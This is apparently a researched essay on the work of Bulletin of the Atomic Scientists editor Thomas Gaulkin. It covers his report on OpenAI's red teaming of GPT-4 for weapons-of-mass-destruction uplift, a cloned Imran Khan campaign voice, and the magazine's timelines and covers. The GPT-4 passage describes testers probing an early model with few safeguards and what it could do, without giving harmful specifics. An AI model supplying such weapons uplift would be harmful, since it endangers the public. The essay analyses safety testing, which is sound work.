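In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text). Later that month, hundreds of people signed an open letter calling for a halt to the development of anything more powerful. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, Gaulkin (2023) looked at what OpenAI had done to find out how dangerous the model was. He disclosed that the Bulletin's president, Rachel Bronson, had signed the letter. He thought the letter might not be entirely at odds with OpenAI's outlook, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was "a little bit scared" and wanted more regulation.

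His main document was OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually used more than 50, in fields from law to nuclear risk. They did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do harm. They worked partly with an early version that followed instructions but had few safety measures, because it showed what the model could do before OpenAI trained it to refuse. OpenAI then added safeguards and had people test the model again.

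In the weapons tests, the red team checked whether GPT-4 could give useful information to people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Gaulkin joked that this might be the first Silicon Valley product launch to cite NATO's definition of weapons proliferation. The testers found that the model could offer general information about how others had acquired such weapons and could criticize a user's plan for obtaining equipment. They also put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert.

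OpenAI withheld most of the details, publishing many sample prompts and answers about hate speech and disinformation but very few about weapons. Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI researcher who worked on this part of the testing, said the aim was to inform well-meaning readers "without informing bad actors". The testers the Bulletin contacted wouldn't describe specific tests either, and the OpenAI researchers who ran them weren't available before publication. Withholding test details is reasonable for this subject, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the search comparison. OpenAI also didn't say how many questions or testers there were.

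Gaulkin's account of the document is accurate but somewhat selective. He called the model's abilities "disquieting" and quoted three sentences listing them, but left out the next sentence, in which OpenAI reported that the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. He also left out OpenAI's paragraph on the model's weaknesses. Its answers were often too vague or impractical to use, or contained mistakes that could set an attacker back, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong. On the other hand, he wrote that there had been "no rigorous testing" of GPT-4's speed against other methods. That may be fair, given how little OpenAI disclosed, but he didn't mention that the testers had made a comparison.

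Most of the reassurance in the article comes from the people he interviewed. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was the only one who had tested the model for OpenAI. She spent about ten hours on it, mostly with the version that lacked safety features, and concluded that it wasn't much more dangerous than Google. She found its detailed, step-by-step responses "a little bit novel", but she "didn't think it was that scary", since malicious people already exist and this was one more tool for them. Kahn studies how AI affects the risk of accidental conflict between countries, and her tests were mostly about disinformation, hacking and tampering with the data that military systems use, so the article's only firsthand account doesn't really address the chemical, biological or nuclear questions the headline brings to mind.

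None of the other three experts told Gaulkin that GPT-4 alone would enable someone to build such a weapon. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research group, was glad that OpenAI had described information as only one ingredient. He saw little sign that the model could help with the scientific work that comes after obtaining materials. John Burden, who studies how to evaluate AI systems at the University of Cambridge, also doubted that research was the biggest obstacle, but he worried that the model could cut the time it takes.

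How much that time matters depends on what stops people. If they lack materials and laboratory skill, saving a few hours of reading on a project that takes months or years changes almost nothing. But if some would-be attackers give up because they can't understand the technical literature, a patient explanation could matter far more than the few hours it saves. OpenAI's comparison can't distinguish these cases because it measured how quickly people finished research questions, not whether they got closer to a weapon. Distinguishing them would take a trial of novices doing practical work, some with the model and some without.

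The experts differed more about what to fear next. Burden thought the biggest risk at the time was someone, possibly a state, using other kinds of AI to design harmful compounds directly. He also worried that a version of GPT-4 without its safeguards would become public, as had happened with a Meta model. "Then all bets are off," he said, because people could train it further on specialized material. Ian Stewart, who ran the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, was more concerned about rival models with weaker safeguards. He also thought connecting ChatGPT to the internet could produce "live shopping lists for weapons". Since the launch, OpenAI had released add-ons that let the model search websites, and Gaulkin couldn't establish whether the testers had used them. Another tester had already generated new chemical compounds by linking GPT-4 to other tools,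 which makes the finding that it couldn't do so alone less reassuring.

Stewart was also hopeful. He thought language models might help monitor nuclear safety, and he wanted more people in his field to learn how the models work. Burden, who had signed the open letter, praised OpenAI for publishing so much but warned that internal testing can tempt companies to "shove things under the rug". Kahn valued the tests mainly for getting policymakers and technologists to talk to each other. "We're not at Terminator," she said. Gaulkin didn't side with any of them, though he quoted Burden last.

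All of this concerns one model in early 2023. Today's models are far more capable and routinely search the web and operate other software. Kahn excluded those changes from her verdict on GPT-4, so it offers no reassurance about later models.

### A cloned voice in Pakistan

Gaulkin returned to AI in the magazine's September 2024 issue, which was about protecting elections and democracy. *The campaign volunteer who used AI to help swing Pakistan's elections* (Gaulkin, 2024) is a six-page interview with Jibran Ilyas, a Chicago-based supporter of the former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan.

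Ilyas was already known for a rally that featured an AI clone of Khan's voice. Ali (2024) described it in *In the "Year of Elections," Is AI on the Ballot?*, an article published in The Nation a few weeks before Pakistan voted. Khan was in jail, and the authorities had restricted public gatherings by his party, so the party held the rally online on December 17, 2023. It lasted nearly five hours and drew more than a million people. Toward the end, the cloned voice gave a speech that the party's media team had based on notes Khan's lawyers smuggled out of prison. The team had made the clone by training an AI program on recordings of his speeches. Ilyas, who masterminded the project, told Ali that he wanted people to feel that Khan was there, "but with the disclaimer" that the voice was artificial.

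The disclaimer matters a great deal because Khan's party used it to tell listeners what they were hearing. Ali contrasted the speech with a fake video in Bangladesh that showed an exiled opposition leader urging his party to keep quiet about Gaza, and mentioned a New Hampshire robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage voting. Both were attempts to deceive people. Usama Khilji, a digital rights activist in Islamabad, thought Khan's speech was an effective way around persecution. But the disclaimer only established where the voice came from. Listeners still had to trust the party that the notes were Khan's and that the finished speech stayed close to them.

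The phrase "help swing" in Gaulkin's title is strong. Candidates backed by Khan's party won more seats than any other group in February 2024, but the party's rivals formed the government. It would be very hard to separate the effect of a cloned voice from the effects of Khan's popularity or anger at his imprisonment.

### The presidential timeline and the Trump tracker

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the US presidential election, the Bulletin published an interactive timeline of "highlights (and low-lights)" in how the Trump and Biden administrations had handled nuclear risk, climate change, disruptive technologies and biosecurity (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

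Gaulkin made it with François Diaz-Maurin, Jessica McKenzie, Matt Field and Sara Goudarzi. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), key moments came from each subject area, and the multimedia staff assembled them so that readers could easily compare the two presidencies. McKenzie, Field and Goudarzi edited the climate, biosecurity and technology coverage, and Diaz-Maurin wrote about nuclear weapons, so each probably chose the entries for one area. Gaulkin also made the photo-illustration.

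The timeline was a better guide for voters than the 2019 debate scorecard because it dealt with what presidents had done. It was still limited, because the editors chose the moments and the two administrations faced different emergencies, with Covid-19 arriving under Trump and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine under Biden. It was also an imperfect test of Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, who as vice president hadn't made the final decisions.

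After Trump returned to office, Gaulkin built a searchable database of the administration's handling of the same kinds of threats, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in April 2025 as *Tracking Trump's approach to existential threats* (2025). In *The best multimedia stories of 2025*, Gaulkin and English (2025) called it the Trump Threat Tracker and said that staying up to date had been one of the year's great challenges. A database suits that problem better than a timeline of selected moments because readers can look up a specific policy.

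In the article, Gaulkin and his co-author wrote of the "strangeness and cruelty" of 2025, called the dismantling of USAID "thoughtless", and invited readers to "take a peek into the void". Both signed the article, so the opinions aren't Gaulkin's alone, but they are the most openly political ones he has put his name to in recent years.

The tracker is the only item in that review with his byline. Erik English made short video versions of the Nuclear Notebook, and outside contributors supplied most of the rest, including a comic about Elon Musk's plans for Mars. One interactive piece, by Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram, explains why companies that sell made-to-order DNA should screen their customers. Screening is a safeguard at the point where someone tries to get materials, which they would still need even with information from a chatbot.

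### Covers and current title

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) credited Gaulkin with the cover of its 80th anniversary issue in December 2025. The magazine returned to print with that issue, so this was presumably the first of his covers to appear on paper. Gaulkin and English counted 602 covers, including this one, since June 1947, when the artist Martyl's design introduced the Doomsday Clock.

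His next cover was for the January 2026 issue, which contained the seven winning stories from "Write Before Midnight", a fiction contest judged by the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson. The cover shows a sunset over water, with the Doomsday Clock on the left side of the sun. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credits Gaulkin with "cover design", so it is unclear whether he also made the picture. John Mecklin, then editor-in-chief, wrote in his introduction that "filling civilization with art" also mattered.

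If Gaulkin made every cover between his December 2022 remark and that issue, the total would be about 19, but these are the only two individual credits found, with none from later in 2026. Sharon Weinberger has since arrived as the magazine's new editor-in-chief, according to the *What's new at the Bulletin* page.

Gaulkin shares the title of multimedia editor with English, who joined as an associate in 2022 and evidently moved up. The newsletter with the January cover calls English "multimedia editor", but he does not appear to have replaced Gaulkin, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) had called both men "multimedia editors" two weeks earlier. The Bulletin was also advertising for an assistant multimedia editor that January, so it seems to have wanted a team of at least three.

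Gaulkin's staff biography gave his title as multimedia editor in March 2025 and still did in August 2026. The Bulletin's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't include staff lists like the one for 2019. There is no sign that "digital editor" was ever his official title. The closest title on the 2019 list, chief digital officer, belonged to a colleague.
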